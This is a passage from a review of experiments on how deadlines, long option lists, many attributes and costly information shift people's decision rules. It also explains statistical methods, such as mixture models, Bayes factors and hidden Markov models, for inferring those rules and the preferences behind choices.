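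To test whether people changed rules, Olschewski and Rieskamp used a mixture model, in which each person follows one of several decision rules. Besides the weighing rule above, the model included three noncompensatory rules, under which a person compares the gambles one payoff at a time and stops at the first noticeable difference. One starts with the most probable payoffs, another with the highest and another with the lowest.

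| | People | Noncompensatory, 30 seconds | Noncompensatory, short deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (2 seconds) | 43 | 4% | 23% |
| Second experiment (about 4 seconds) | 60 | 21% | 38% |

The increases are similar, at 19 and 17 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the second just includes no change. When Olschewski and Rieskamp classified people individually, noncompensatory rules better described 1 person without time pressure and 8 with it in the first experiment, and 10 and 22 in the second. Most people in both experiments therefore kept weighing trade-offs under pressure, but less reliably. Even when the model allowed for noncompensatory rules, choice consistency fell under pressure and risk preference didn't change.

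The new rules probably don't explain the extra risk-taking either. The most common one starts by comparing the gambles' lowest payoffs, and the safer gamble usually has the better lowest payoff. People who adopted this rule should therefore have taken fewer risks, but the group as a whole took more. A preference learner could wrongly infer a strong dislike of risk from choices made with this rule.

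The estimates depend on which rules the model includes. Olschewski and Rieskamp acknowledge that other noncompensatory rules might explain more of the change, and they assumed that each person used one rule throughout a condition. Someone who used a different shortcut, or used one only occasionally, could therefore appear to be weighing the options carelessly. More people may have changed rules than the model estimates.

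### Dropping the least useful attributes

One shortcut missing from that model is to ignore the minor attributes and weigh the rest. *Satisficing in split-second decision making is characterized by strategic cue discounting* (Oh, Beck and colleagues, 2016) reports signs of it at much shorter deadlines. People guessed which of two figures would "win". The figures could differ in colour, shape, contour and the direction of their lines. These features had weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, assigned at random for each person, and people had to learn the weights from feedback. They made 480 choices with 2 seconds for each, the first half as training, and then 240 more with a limit of 750 milliseconds for 43 people and 500 milliseconds for another 36.

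Oh and colleagues compared 16 models of how people chose: 15 that each weighed a different combination of the four features, and take-the-best. When people had 2 seconds, the model that weighed all four features fit both groups best. At 750 milliseconds the best-fitting model left out the least useful feature, and at 500 milliseconds it left out the two least useful. Leaving these features out reduces accuracy only a little in this task. Someone who knows the weights still makes the best choice 97% of the time without the weakest feature, and 87% of the time without the weakest two.

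The evidence that people ignored weaker features under time pressure is much stronger for the 500-millisecond deadline than for the 750-millisecond one. If people had stopped using the weakest feature, they would have had to guess when the figures differed only in that feature. But on those trials the 750-millisecond group chose correctly 60% of the time under pressure, compared with 59% before. Each person had only 16 such trials in each phase, so the test is weak. In the 500-millisecond group, accuracy on trials that depended on the two weakest features fell from 60% to 49%, as expected if people were ignoring those features. They answered these trials in 0.37 seconds on average, so they don't seem to have run out of time. Everyone did the trials with the tight deadline last, though, so tiredness or habit may have contributed.

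A third experiment, with 39 people, used separate pictures for the features instead of combining them in one figure. With 3 seconds, no single description clearly fitted best. With 750 milliseconds, people seemed to use only the most useful feature and to guess when it was the same on both sides. Someone using take-the-best would have moved on to the next feature. In a dissertation covering the same experiments, Oh accepts that some people may have been trying to use take-the-best but did not have time to reach the next feature.

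People were poor at describing the rules they used. Those in the 750-millisecond group with combined figures reported using an average of 2.6 features before the time pressure and 1.8 under it, a change in the right direction. But only 5 of the 43 gave an account that matched the best-fitting descriptions of their choices in both phases.

Dropping attributes is a milder problem for inferring preferences than following the lexicographic rule. A hurried renter who ignores light but still weighs safety against rent won't seem to have a strict priority. The renter will seem to have one only if the deadline is so tight that they use a single attribute.

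### Whether the simpler rule is also the faster one

The step counts in the previous section suggest that deciding by one attribute should be quicker than counting up several. In *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) tested this by teaching 206 people either tallying or take-the-best, then asking them to use that rule under a deadline to predict which of two countries would have the higher GDP. Each question showed seven economic statistics in a new order, with coloured ticks and crosses marking which country was ahead on each. The two rules gave different answers to every question.

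With a 2-second limit, people who had learned tallying followed their rule about as well as before, but people who had learned take-the-best did much worse. Their choices matched only a reduced version of the rule more often than chance, in which a person checks the most important statistic and guesses if it is a tie. Take-the-best required them to search a shuffled list for that statistic, whereas tallying only required counting coloured ticks, which can be done at a glance. Take-the-best was also harder to use from the start. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love excluded 26% of the people who learned it, mostly for errors late in practice or missed deadlines, compared with 1% of those who learned tallying.

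They then changed the display, replacing the coloured marks with words such as "better" and "worse" and always listing the statistics in order of importance. With 194 new people, the result reversed, and the deadline hurt tallying more than take-the-best.

The researchers told people which rule to use, so the experiments show what people can do in 2 seconds, not which rule they would choose. But if people tend to pick rules that are easy to carry out, the effect of a deadline will depend on the layout. A rental app that always lists safety first makes a safety-first rule quick to use. If the app instead shuffles the attributes and marks the better flat on each one in green, a hurried renter may find it easier to count the green marks.

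People can also weigh several attributes quickly. In *Fast and effective* (2018), Brusovansky and colleagues had 26 people choose the better of two job candidates 600 times, using three to five attributes with stated weights. Under a time limit meant to force intuitive decisions, people took about 1.5 seconds per choice and were right about 86% of the time. The researchers classified 59% of them as using weighted addition and 29% as using take-the-best. Those who used weighted addition were more accurate than those who used take-the-best, and no slower.

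At that speed, people can't be doing the step-by-step arithmetic that took 25 seconds in Bettman and colleagues' experiment. Brusovansky and colleagues suggest that people can estimate weighted averages automatically. If so, the step counts greatly overstate the effort of weighing. Or people may look at one randomly picked attribute per choice, as Atun and colleagues describe, and only appear to weigh them all. Either way, a deadline of a second or two doesn't force most people to give one attribute strict priority.

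### How tight the deadline has to be

Most of these experiments compare only two time limits, so they can't show how short a limit must be before people start to change their decision rule. *The ticking time bomb* (Franco-Watkins, Davis and Johnson, 2016) used six limits, from 18 seconds down to 3. In it, 129 students judged which of three films had earned the most, using four yes-or-no clues. They were told how strongly each clue predicted earnings, and the screen showed a clue only while the student was looking at it. Weighted addition and the lexicographic rule gave different answers to each question.

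Students made fewer choices that fitted weighted addition when time was shortest. Across all 28 questions, including some with no time limit, about 38% of students chose in line with weighted addition at least 19 times, and only about 5% chose in line with the lexicographic rule that often. The remaining 57% fitted neither rule consistently. This group would include people who changed rules as the time limit changed, but also people who made many mistakes.

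The order of the deadlines may matter too. Among students with weaker working memory, 41% used weighted addition consistently when the limit started at 18 seconds and shrank, but only 24% did when it started at 3 seconds and grew. Students with stronger working memory showed the opposite pattern, with 33% using it consistently when the limit shrank and 55% when it grew. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant. Still, the result for students with weaker working memory fits the evidence of habit in Bröder and Schiffer's experiment.

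A deadline's length in seconds is a poor measure of time pressure by itself, because some choices take much longer than others. Comparing the deadline with the time people take when they aren't hurried gives a better measure.

| Experiment | Usual time | Limit | Change in rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and colleagues, 10 students | 26 s of reading | 25 s | None found |
| Payne and colleagues, 16 students | 26 s of reading | 15 s | Slightly more reading by attribute |
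| Olschewski and Rieskamp, second experiment | 4.3 s | About 4.1 s | 17 points more noncompensatory, possibly none |
| Olschewski and Rieskamp, first experiment | 3.6 s | 2 s | 19 points more noncompensatory |
| Oh and colleagues, combined figures | 0.7 s | 0.75 s | One of four features dropped, weak evidence |
| Oh and colleagues, combined figures | 0.7 s | 0.5 s | Two of four features dropped |
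| Oh and colleagues, separate pictures | 1.1 s | 0.75 s | Only the best feature used |

The evidence that people changed their decision rule is weak or absent when the time limit was close to the time they usually took, but there was at least some sign of a change in every case where the limit was more than a quarter shorter. The experiments differ too much in their tasks and measures to give an exact threshold, but a renter who has an hour for a decision that normally takes ten minutes probably won't change rules because of the deadline.

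The best estimates of the effect's size are the 17- and 19-point increases in Olschewski and Rieskamp's experiments, or roughly one person in five or six. Far more people became less consistent, including almost everyone in the first experiment. Both experiments used choices between gambles. In most of the other experiments, the researchers supplied the weights or the questions had correct answers, so there is less evidence about how deadlines affect choices that depend on people's own values. Dhar and Nowlis's *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* reports five consumer studies whose results fit greater use of noncompensatory rules under time pressure. But their main measure was whether people put off choosing, which is only indirect evidence of the rule people used.

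The averages also hide differences between people. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* (Kocher, Schindler and colleagues, 2019) found that people vary considerably in how well they cope with time pressure, and that measures of cognitive ability and intellectual efficiency help predict who can keep their decision strategy. Two renters with the same values and the same deadline could therefore appear to have different priorities because only one still has time to weigh the rent.

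## Experiments with more options, more attributes and costly information

Someone with a month to find a flat is under little time pressure, but they may have eighty flats to compare, twenty facts to read about each, or an agent to phone for every fact. In experiments, adding options changes how most people choose, while adding attributes does so less reliably. The effect of costly information depends on what makes it costly.

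### More options

The best-known evidence comes from a 1976 experiment in which John Payne asked people to choose an apartment, sometimes from a pair and sometimes from a longer list. With two options, people used compensatory rules. With more, they seemed to use elimination by aspects or the conjunctive rule, under which a person rejects any option that falls below a minimum on any attribute. *Contingent Decision Behavior*, Payne's 1982 review, reports that 17 of the 18 people made this shift. In *Risky choice* (1978), Payne and Braunstein found a weaker version with gambles that had three possible outcomes, where 14 of 25 people shifted as the number of gambles grew.

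Much of the evidence for elimination comes from what people read before choosing. If there are ten flats with three attributes each, a person using the weighted additive rule reads all three scores for every flat, 30 in total. A person using the lexicographic rule reads only the safety score for each flat, ten in total, unless there is a tie. A person who rejects every flat that scores below 5 for safety, and then weighs the three that are left, reads one score for each rejected flat and three for each remaining one, 16 in total. Someone who reads much more about some flats than others has therefore probably eliminated some and weighed the rest.

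Uneven reading doesn't prove elimination, though, because a person who weighs everything may also skip scores. Suppose they have worked out that flat B totals 7.0, and the next flat scores 3 for safety. Even with tens for rent and light, that flat could total only 1.5 + 3 + 2 = 6.5, so they can skip its other scores. They will seem to require at least 4 for safety. But if the best flat so far totalled only 6.0, they would read on about any flat scoring more than 2 for safety, whereas a real minimum wouldn't depend on the best total so far.

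Elimination can lead a preference learner to the wrong weights even when the person weighs the surviving options perfectly. Suppose a renter with the usual weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 requires at least 5 for safety when the list is long. One flat scores 4, 10 and 10, for a total of 7.0, and another scores 6, 7 and 7, for a total of 6.5. From the long list, the renter takes the second flat because the first fails the safety requirement. Offered only these two, the renter would weigh everything and take the first. A learner that assumes weighted addition can fit the choice from the long list only with a safety weight above 0.6. With data on which flats survived, it could estimate the weights from those alone and get them about right.

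Payne points out that people who choose by elimination have no ranking of the rejected options to fall back on. If their chosen option is unavailable, as can happen in a busy rental market, they may have to start again. Someone who expects to lose their first choice therefore has a reason to weigh the options from the beginning, even if the list is long.

Many later experiments can't show elimination followed by weighing, because they offer only two options. When a person rules out one of two flats, there is nothing left to weigh the other against. Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, reviewed 28 studies of how people choose when all the information is in front of them, and every study used pairs of options. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, reviewed their own laboratories' experiments, none of which had more than three options.

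Some recent experiments do use large sets of options. In *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice* (Thomas, Molter and Krajbich, 2021), people chose from 9, 16, 25 or 36 options according to their own tastes. The paper compares models in which people find the best option, stop at one that is good enough, or build up evidence for whatever they are looking at. In the models that fitted best, looking at an option affects the choice as well as reflecting interest in it. If so, a flat that happens to catch the eye on a crowded page could have an advantage that a learner would mistake for value. The models treat each option as a whole, so comparing them doesn't test whether people eliminate options by attribute.

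In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, people first rated the items and later chose from sets that came in four sizes. The researchers compared the rating of each chosen item with that of the best item on display. People fell further short of the best item in larger sets, mainly in the condition meant to make choosing easier by offering more appealing items. This is evidence that choices from long lists are a poorer guide to people's own ratings, but it doesn't identify the cause. Even someone choosing at random would usually fall further short in a larger set, because the best of many items tends to be better than the best of a few.

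People may also eliminate options by a rule more flexible than a fixed minimum. *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice* (Dubey, Sarkar and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes that people reject an option when its gains and losses across attributes are too far out of balance, and that their tolerance for imbalance can change with the context. A renter might accept a low safety score in an otherwise decent flat but reject the same score in a flat with a spectacular view. Dubey and colleagues have so far tested this idea only in simulations.

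Online shops could provide better data on elimination. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) points out that these shops routinely let shoppers filter products by features such as ratings, dimensions and delivery time. If a renter tells a website to hide every flat rated below 5 for safety, the site has a record of the requirement and of the flats that met it. But filtering takes almost no effort, so the renter may set a minimum that they would relax for the right flat.

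### More attributes

Adding attributes had less effect in the early experiments. Payne's 1976 experiment gave no evidence that people changed their decision rule when each option had more attributes. A 1979 experiment by Olshavsky had the same result, although people became more selective about which attributes they used. Payne's review also describes studies in which more information made people more confident but made their choices more variable and lower in quality.

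Pachur reviewed later studies in which people could see every attribute of both options and researchers classified each person as using a compensatory or a noncompensatory rule. The share of people using a noncompensatory rule ranged from 0% to 81% across the studies. In one study, almost two-thirds of airport customs officers seemed to use take-the-best when deciding from written profiles which passengers to search. In others, almost everyone used a compensatory rule.

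Pachur noticed that studies with few noncompensatory choosers usually had few attributes and used the same symbols for all of them, such as plus and minus signs. Studies with many such choosers usually had more attributes and described each in its own terms, such as "brown" or "green" for one and "round" or "wedge" for another. Because the number of attributes and the way they were described tended to vary together, the review alone couldn't show which mattered.

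Pachur's proposed explanation comes from research on vision. People can tell at a glance how many objects they see if there are no more than about four, which psychologists call subitizing. With more objects, they have to count, which takes more time and effort. Someone comparing two flats with four attributes each might therefore see at once that one has three good points and the other has two. With eight attributes, they would often have to count, so basing the decision on the most important attribute would save more effort. Subitizing most naturally supports tallying, but Pachur suggests that people may be able to combine weighted attributes in a similar way.

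Pachur tested this in two experiments, in which people judged which of two diamonds was more valuable. The screen showed four or eight attributes, such as size and clarity, each with a weight and a symbol for a high or low value. Some people saw the same two symbols for every attribute, and others saw a different pair for each. Everyone practised until they knew what the symbols meant, so that reading them would take little effort. They then judged 120 pairs of diamonds at their own pace, without being told whether they were right.

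| | People | Compensatory rule | Take-the-best | Error rate of those using a compensatory rule | Median time per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 4 attributes | 40 | 88% | 13% | 0.08 | 4.5 s |
| First experiment, 8 attributes | 40 | 50% | 45% | 0.19 | 9.3 s |
| Second experiment, 4 attributes | 80 | 90% | 1% | 0.08 | 4.4 s |
| Second experiment, 8 attributes | 80 | 79% | 10% | 0.29 | 12.0 s |

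In both experiments, more people used take-the-best when there were eight attributes, but the increase was 33 percentage points in the first and only 9 in the second. The second experiment included more practice with the symbols and offered breaks, so weighing may have been less tiring. Its participants also came from Berlin instead of Basel. It was also harder to tell which rule people used in the second experiment, because weighted addition and take-the-best predicted different choices for only 18 of its 120 eight-attribute pairs, compared with all of them in the first.

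Using different symbols for each attribute had no reliable effect. In the first experiment, with eight attributes, 12 of 20 people used take-the-best when the symbols varied and 6 of 20 when they didn't. In the second, the figures were 5 and 3 out of 40. Pachur's analysis favours the number of attributes as the only cause, though it could have missed a moderate effect of the symbols in groups this small.

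The response times support the idea that weighing becomes much harder beyond about four attributes. In the first experiment, people who used a compensatory rule took more than three times as long with eight attributes as with four, although they had only twice as much information. People who used take-the-best took about the same time in both conditions. If weighing becomes much harder only beyond about four attributes, that would also explain why people can weigh three to five in a second and a half, as Brusovansky and colleagues found.

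The higher error rates are harder to interpret, because the diamonds in the first experiment's eight-attribute pairs were also closer in overall value. The better diamond's weighted total was higher by about 0.3 on average, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 for the various kinds of four-attribute pair. This smaller difference may partly explain why people made more mistakes.

Another result doesn't fit neatly with the four-item limit. In Bobadilla-Suarez and Love's experiment, people who had learned tallying could still use it on seven coloured marks with two seconds to decide. Perhaps they could see which colour was in the majority without knowing the exact number.

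The theory based on step counts predicted that extra attributes would clearly push people towards choosing on one attribute only if they had a dominant concern. In Pachur's experiments, the top attribute's share of the total weight fell from 30% with four attributes to about 20% with eight, yet take-the-best became more common. It picks the diamond with the higher weighted total in 92% of all possible four-attribute pairs, but only 84% of eight-attribute pairs. Some people apparently accepted this lower accuracy to avoid the extra work. A learner watching them might conclude that size had become more important, when its relative importance had fallen.

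### Facts that people have to remember or find

Even when information is free, remembering it or looking for it can take effort. In a 2003 experiment by Bröder and Schiffer, some people compared options using facts they had memorised, while others had the facts on a screen. Pachur reports that 44% of those relying on memory used take-the-best, compared with 20% of those using the screen.

How people decide also depends on what they find easy to remember. Bröder and Schiffer had found that people were more likely to weigh the evidence when they had learned it from pictures, and suggested that this was because pictures were easier to recall than words. Platzer and Bröder (2012), in *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*, found a different explanation. In the original pictures, one of the less important clues was more eye-catching than the most important one.

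Platzer and Bröder's 67 students learned what ten murder suspects had been wearing, then judged from memory which of two was more likely to be guilty. The more witnesses agreed on an item of clothing, the more important it was as a clue. Among students who had seen pictures of the clothing, 71% used take-the-best when the most important clue was also the most eye-catching, but only 29% did when it was the least eye-catching. Among those who had read descriptions instead, the figures were 56% and 47%. With only 16 or 17 students in each group, the difference between the 29% group and the others was barely statistically significant. But in that group, students who used take-the-best were slower than those who weighed the clues, as one would expect if ignoring a vivid memory takes effort.

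A few people may decide based on whatever they remember first. Bröder and Newell describe a reanalysis in which several participants seemed to recall the clues from easiest to hardest to remember and stop at the first that distinguished the options. If a renter did this after a day of viewings, their choices could show a strict priority for light just because sunny rooms are memorable. A learner would then rank the wrong attribute first and give it too much weight. Platzer and Bröder tested whether people used a similar rule, deciding by the most eye-catching clue, and found nobody who did.

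Information that is already on a screen can also take effort to find. Söllner, Bröder and Hilbig (2013), in *Deliberation versus automaticity in decision making*, asked people which of two invented cities was larger. Some people saw the clues in a table, while others saw them as letters scattered over a blank map, sometimes mixed with irrelevant letters. With the table, people's choices, speed and confidence mostly fitted a fast process that takes in all the clues at once. When people had to search, more of them seemed to work through the clues step by step.

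That result is only indirect evidence for a shift to noncompensatory rules. Söllner and colleagues' step-by-step rules include weighted addition and tallying as well as take-the-best, so a person who stops taking everything in at a glance can still let strengths make up for weaknesses. For example, a cluttered listing might slow a renter down without making safety a strict priority.

### Paying for information

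The simplest way to make information costly is to charge for it. Bröder and Newell review several experiments that charged people for clues in a stock market game like the one Rieskamp modelled. When the price rose, people bought fewer clues, but on average they still bought more than take-the-best requires. In one experiment, 38% of participants kept paying for a useless clue.

In another experiment, where clues were expensive, about 65% of people made choices that fitted take-the-best. However, they could buy the clues only in order of importance, which probably made take-the-best more likely. High prices may also have put people off buying clues that were worth the price. If so, their choices would show that they disliked paying, but not that they had found a good rule for the task.

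To separate these possibilities, Bröder and colleagues kept the price of information the same and varied what people could earn from their choices. In some versions of the game, the extra clues improved decisions enough to cover their price, while in others people would earn more in the long run by using take-the-best. Across 11 groups of people who were new to the game, the share using take-the-best rose with its relative payoff (a correlation of 0.83). So people respond to how well a rule pays, beyond any reluctance to spend. The correlation is between group averages, though, and a substantial share of people in every group used the less profitable rule. Habit also weakened this response when the payoffs changed, as in the Bröder and Schiffer experiment that Rieskamp reanalysed.

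### Choosing a rule and carrying it out

Bröder and Newell also report evidence against the idea that people take shortcuts because weighing is too much effort. In one version of the stock market game, take-the-best paid slightly better than weighing. Half the participants had to listen for the number nine in a stream of digits while deciding. If weighing took much more effort than take-the-best, this distraction should have led more people to use take-the-best. Instead, only 26% of the distracted participants used it, compared with 60% of the undistracted ones.

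Results from intelligence tests were similar. In games where take-the-best paid better, the people who used it scored slightly higher on average than those who weighed the clues. Bröder and Newell conclude that working out which rule suits the task is harder than applying it. People tend to begin by looking at all the information, perhaps because it feels safer. Discovering that they can ignore some of it takes attention, so distracted people may never do so.

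This is a reasonable explanation of the stock market results, but no one directly measured the effort of choosing a rule. The explanation also depends on the clues being easy to see. When people had to recall the clues from memory, similar distractions made take-the-best more common, as the effort-saving theory predicts. Bröder and Newell limit their conclusion to moderately complex tasks, since their experiments had at most six clues, almost all with only two possible values.

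Pachur's results suggest that carrying out a rule does become hard with eight attributes, since people who weighed them all took far longer and made more mistakes. Together, the experiments suggest that weighing a few visible attributes takes little effort, but weighing many attributes, or recalling them from memory, takes considerably more. Distraction could therefore make a renter more likely to decide on safety alone when remembering the flats, but less likely to adopt a worthwhile shortcut when reading a short list, so a preference learner can't correct for it just by assuming that distracted people take shortcuts.

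### From correct answers to personal preferences

In experiments with murder suspects, companies and diamonds, the researcher sets the importance of each clue but can still misclassify people's decision rules. Someone who gave size far more importance than the screen suggested could weigh every attribute and still choose the same diamonds as someone using take-the-best. Partly for this reason, Pachur used response times as well as choices, since people using take-the-best should be slower when the most important attribute is tied. Adding response times changed the classification of five of the 80 people in the first experiment, mostly from take-the-best to weighted addition. This mistake is easier to make in experiments with flats, where the researcher also has to estimate the weights.

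The findings about the number of options are the most relevant to personal preferences, because many of them came from studies of preferences. People in the 1976 experiment chose apartments, and most of the early research on task size involved consumers' buying decisions, according to *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior*, a study of bank loan officers. The evidence on the number of attributes is weaker. Payne's apartment experiment found no change in decision rule. Pachur's experiments did find a change, but they used judgements of value. The two sets of experiments also differed in other ways, including how people got the information, so it isn't clear whether a longer description of each apartment would make renters more likely to choose based on one attribute.

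The experiments on changed payoffs probably carry over least. In the stock market game, people could learn that a rule paid well by using it repeatedly and seeing what they earned. A renter moves every few years and never finds out what living in the other flat would have been like. Bröder and Newell argue that the similar effects of task demands on judgements and preferences point to similar mental processes. Their argument is more convincing for the effort of finding or remembering facts than for learning which rule pays best, because that effort doesn't depend on whether the question has a correct answer.

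Evidence from real purchases also shows that the effort of finding information affects which attributes people use to choose. Payne describes a 1977 study by Russo of supermarket shoppers, who could use unit prices, such as the price per ounce, to compare packages of different sizes. They used these prices more when the shop gathered them into an organised list. A learner comparing purchases before and after the list went up could easily conclude that the shoppers had come to care more about price, when only the ease of comparing prices had changed.

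## Estimating the decision rule from choices, person by person and trial by trial

Researchers infer a person's decision rule by comparing their choices with those that each rule predicts. This is how a researcher can report, for example, that 45% of people used take-the-best. Pachur points out that researchers make this comparison in different ways, which may be one reason their results vary so much. Some count how many choices each rule predicts correctly, while others calculate how probable the person's choices would be under each rule. The second method takes more work, but researchers can extend it to people who change rules partway through a session.

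### Ten choices by one renter

Suppose a renter chooses between two flats ten times, and the researcher already knows the renter's weights. In each choice, the lexicographic rule and weighted addition favour different flats. The renter follows the lexicographic rule's recommendation seven times and weighted addition's three times. Assume that a person using either rule mistakenly picks the flat it doesn't favour 10% of the time.

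If the renter used the lexicographic rule throughout, three of the ten choices were mistakes. If they used weighted addition, seven were. The likelihood of a rule is the probability of the observed choices if the person followed that rule:

L(lexicographic) = 0.9<sup>7</sup> × 0.1<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.00048

L(weighted addition) = 0.1<sup>7</sup> × 0.9<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.00000007

Both numbers are small because any exact sequence of ten choices is improbable. The comparison depends on their ratio, which is 9<sup>4</sup>, or 6,561 to 1 in favour of the lexicographic rule.

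To find the probability that the renter used each rule, the researcher also needs a prior probability, meaning how likely each rule was before the choices were observed. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. If both rules were equally likely beforehand, the posterior odds are also 6,561 to 1. If only one renter in a hundred uses the lexicographic rule, they are still about 66 to 1.

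A mixture model, such as the one Olschewski and Rieskamp used for choices under deadlines, applies this reasoning to a whole group. It uses everyone's choices to estimate how common each rule is, and those estimates serve as the prior for each person.

### Letting the rule vary from choice to choice

The odds of 6,561 to 1 compare only using the lexicographic rule every time with using weighted addition every time. But a person who always uses the lexicographic rule, with a 10% error rate, would make three or more mistakes in ten choices only about 7% of the time, so the renter may have used both rules.

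Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013), in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, allow for this by having the person draw a rule afresh for each choice. Call the probability of drawing the lexicographic rule λ. The renter can then take the lexicographic flat either by following that rule correctly or by making a mistake with weighted addition:

P(lexicographic flat) = 0.9λ + 0.1(1 − λ) = 0.1 + 0.8λ

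The renter took that flat 70% of the time, and setting the formula equal to 0.7 gives λ = 0.75. The best estimate is therefore that the renter used the lexicographic rule for three-quarters of the choices. The model also gives a probability for each single choice. When the renter took the lexicographic flat, the chance that they were using the lexicographic rule is

0.75 × 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 96%

When they took the other flat, there is a 75% chance (0.25 × 0.9 / 0.3) that they were using weighted addition and a 25% chance that they were using the lexicographic rule and slipped.

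Ten choices are too few to estimate λ precisely. If every value of λ was equally likely beforehand, the 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.96. It isn't even clear that the renter used two rules. The ten choices are 4.6 times as probable with λ = 0.75 as under the lexicographic rule alone, but this comparison favors the two-rule explanation because 0.75 is the value of λ that fits best.

Scheibehenne and colleagues use a fairer measure, the Bayes factor, which averages the likelihood over all possible values of λ. The ratio then falls to about 1.9, which is hardly any evidence. If the renter had chosen the lexicographic flat all ten times, the Bayes factor would have favoured the single rule by about 10 to 1. A mixture with λ = 1 would fit those choices just as well, but the mixture model also allowed for many other outcomes that didn't happen.

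Scheibehenne and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto, in which 40 people made 168 choices using six clues. Feedback rewarded take-the-best for half of the people and weighted addition for the other half. In the last 48 choices, weighted addition alone better described 14 of the 20 people in the weighted-addition group, but a mixture of both rules better described 16 of the 20 in the take-the-best group. On average, the take-the-best group used take-the-best for an estimated 71% of their choices, and the weighted-addition group used it for an estimated 10%. Most people in the take-the-best group therefore seem to have kept using weighted addition some of the time, even after more than a hundred rounds of feedback.

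When Scheibehenne and colleagues analysed each group as a whole, the evidence for a mixture of rules exceeded a million to one in both groups. But a group can show a mixture even if none of its members switch rules. When the researchers simulated a group in which 18 people always used one rule and two always used the other, the evidence for a mixture was again overwhelming. To show that people change rules, a researcher has to find the mixture within individuals.

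### Rules that last for several choices

A model that draws a rule afresh for each choice doesn't use the order of the choices, which can help show whether a person changed rules partway through. Suppose the renter's three weighted-addition choices were the last three of the ten. A person who switched from the lexicographic rule to weighted addition after the seventh choice would have made no mistakes. Averaged over every possible change point and both directions, the choices are about 26 times as probable with one change of rule as with a fresh draw each time. If the three choices had instead come second, fifth and eighth, the evidence would favour fresh draws by about 21 to 1.

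*Strategy Inference and Switch Detection Method Generalizes to Category Learning* (Hough, Gluck and Lee, 2020) describes a method for finding such change points that Lee, Gluck and Walsh published in 2019. The method allows for rule switches at any point in a session, and it uses data on both what people chose and how they processed the information in each trial. Hough and colleagues found that it could also detect rules and switches in an experiment where people learned to categorise faces.

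*Modeling Strategy Switches in Multi-attribute Decision Making* (Lee and Gluck, 2021) extended the method to estimate how readily each person and group switches rules, and which rule people tend to move to, and applied it to five earlier experiments. The model starts with some probability that a person never switches, so it adds a change point only when the choices support one. The published code, *Switching Strategies*, allows up to five switches per person. In one of the data sets, 38 people made 120 choices each, and the candidate rules were take-the-best, tallying, weighted addition and guessing.

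In *Strategy Switching in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Hu, Shen and Dai (2023) estimated how common switching is within a session of a different kind of task, the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks and learn from wins and losses which decks pay. They compared three single-strategy models with one in which people switch between learning each deck's value and following a simple rule based on the last result. The switching model was the best fit for about half of the 617 people.

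In a second study, Hu and colleagues had 160 people draw 100 cards and 161 people draw 200, and the switching model was the best fit for a larger share of those who drew 200. They conclude that longer sessions lead to more switching. But longer sessions also produce more data, which makes the same amount of switching easier to detect. People in this task also learn as they go, so a renter with known preferences might switch less.

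A hidden Markov model also allows for runs without setting a maximum number of switches. The rule in use is a hidden state, and the probability of using each rule next depends on which one the person is using now. If a renter has a 90% chance of keeping the same rule after each choice, a run lasts ten choices on average.

The choices just before and after a given choice help to identify the rule behind it. Suppose people use the lexicographic and weighted-addition rules equally often, with a 10% error rate for each. Taken alone, a choice that fits the lexicographic rule has a 90% chance of having come from it. That chance drops to 30% if the choices on either side fit weighted addition, because one error is more likely than two quick changes of rule. It rises above 99% if the choices on either side also fit the lexicographic rule.

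Recent hidden Markov models of decision making mostly separate attention from inattention. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) models people as alternating between an engaged state, in which they learn from rewards, and a lapsed state, in which they guess. Such a model could keep researchers from mistaking a burst of careless choices in the middle of a session for a change of rule, but it doesn't show whether an engaged person is weighing several attributes or using only one.

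*Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) speeds up the fitting of these models by training a neural network on simulated data. The trained network can then quickly estimate the hidden states in new data, and its estimates came close to those from the standard method. The paper applies the technique to an experiment on fast decisions, in which people seemed to switch between modes of responding as the incentives changed.

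### Rules that depend on the task

If deadlines and long lists change how people choose, a model can build that in by letting the probability of each rule depend on the task conditions. With D = 1 for choices under a deadline and D = 0 for the rest, the usual form is

ln(λ / (1 − λ)) = a + bD

where b is the effect of the deadline. A renter who uses the lexicographic rule for 20% of unhurried choices and 75% of hurried ones has a = −1.39 and b = 2.49. The same approach works with hidden states. In *Shared hidden-factor information framework for multiple behavioral tasks* (2026), a person's chance of moving between the engaged and lapsed states depends on other measured variables.

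This model is useful for inferring preferences because it lets the renter keep one set of weights while the deadline changes only the decision rule. However, the researcher has assumed that the weights are constant, so a fair test also needs a rival model in which the deadline changes the weights and the rule stays the same.

Some theories go further and say that a visible feature of the task completely determines the rule. Scheibehenne and colleagues tested this using an experiment in which people learned to predict how fast a wildfire would spread. Fires spread fastest in very weak and very strong winds, so the relationship was a U-shaped curve. For some people, the colour of the display usually showed which half of the curve applied, so they could learn one simple rule for each colour. Clear evidence showed that 8 of 24 people did this. When the colours were random, only one person's answers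 fitted a separate rule for each colour. Even a reliable signal therefore led only a minority to use different rules. An average effect of a deadline could likewise come from a few people who change completely while the rest don't change.

### Errors that look like switching

In the ten-choice example, the estimate of 75% depends on knowing that people slip 10% of the time. If the error rate is unknown, the same choices fit a renter who always uses the lexicographic rule but slips 30% of the time. Either way, the renter has a 70% chance of choosing the lexicographic flat on every trial, so no number of similar choices could distinguish the two explanations. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) notes more generally that mixtures usually can't be recovered from yes-or-no outcomes alone, though having several choices from each person and varying the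 options at random helps.

One remedy is to add pairs in which both rules favour the same flat. In 20 such choices, a person who mixes the rules and slips 10% of the time should make about two mistakes, while a person who does not mix them but slips 30% of the time should make about six. If the renter makes two, the evidence favours mixing by about 10 to 1.

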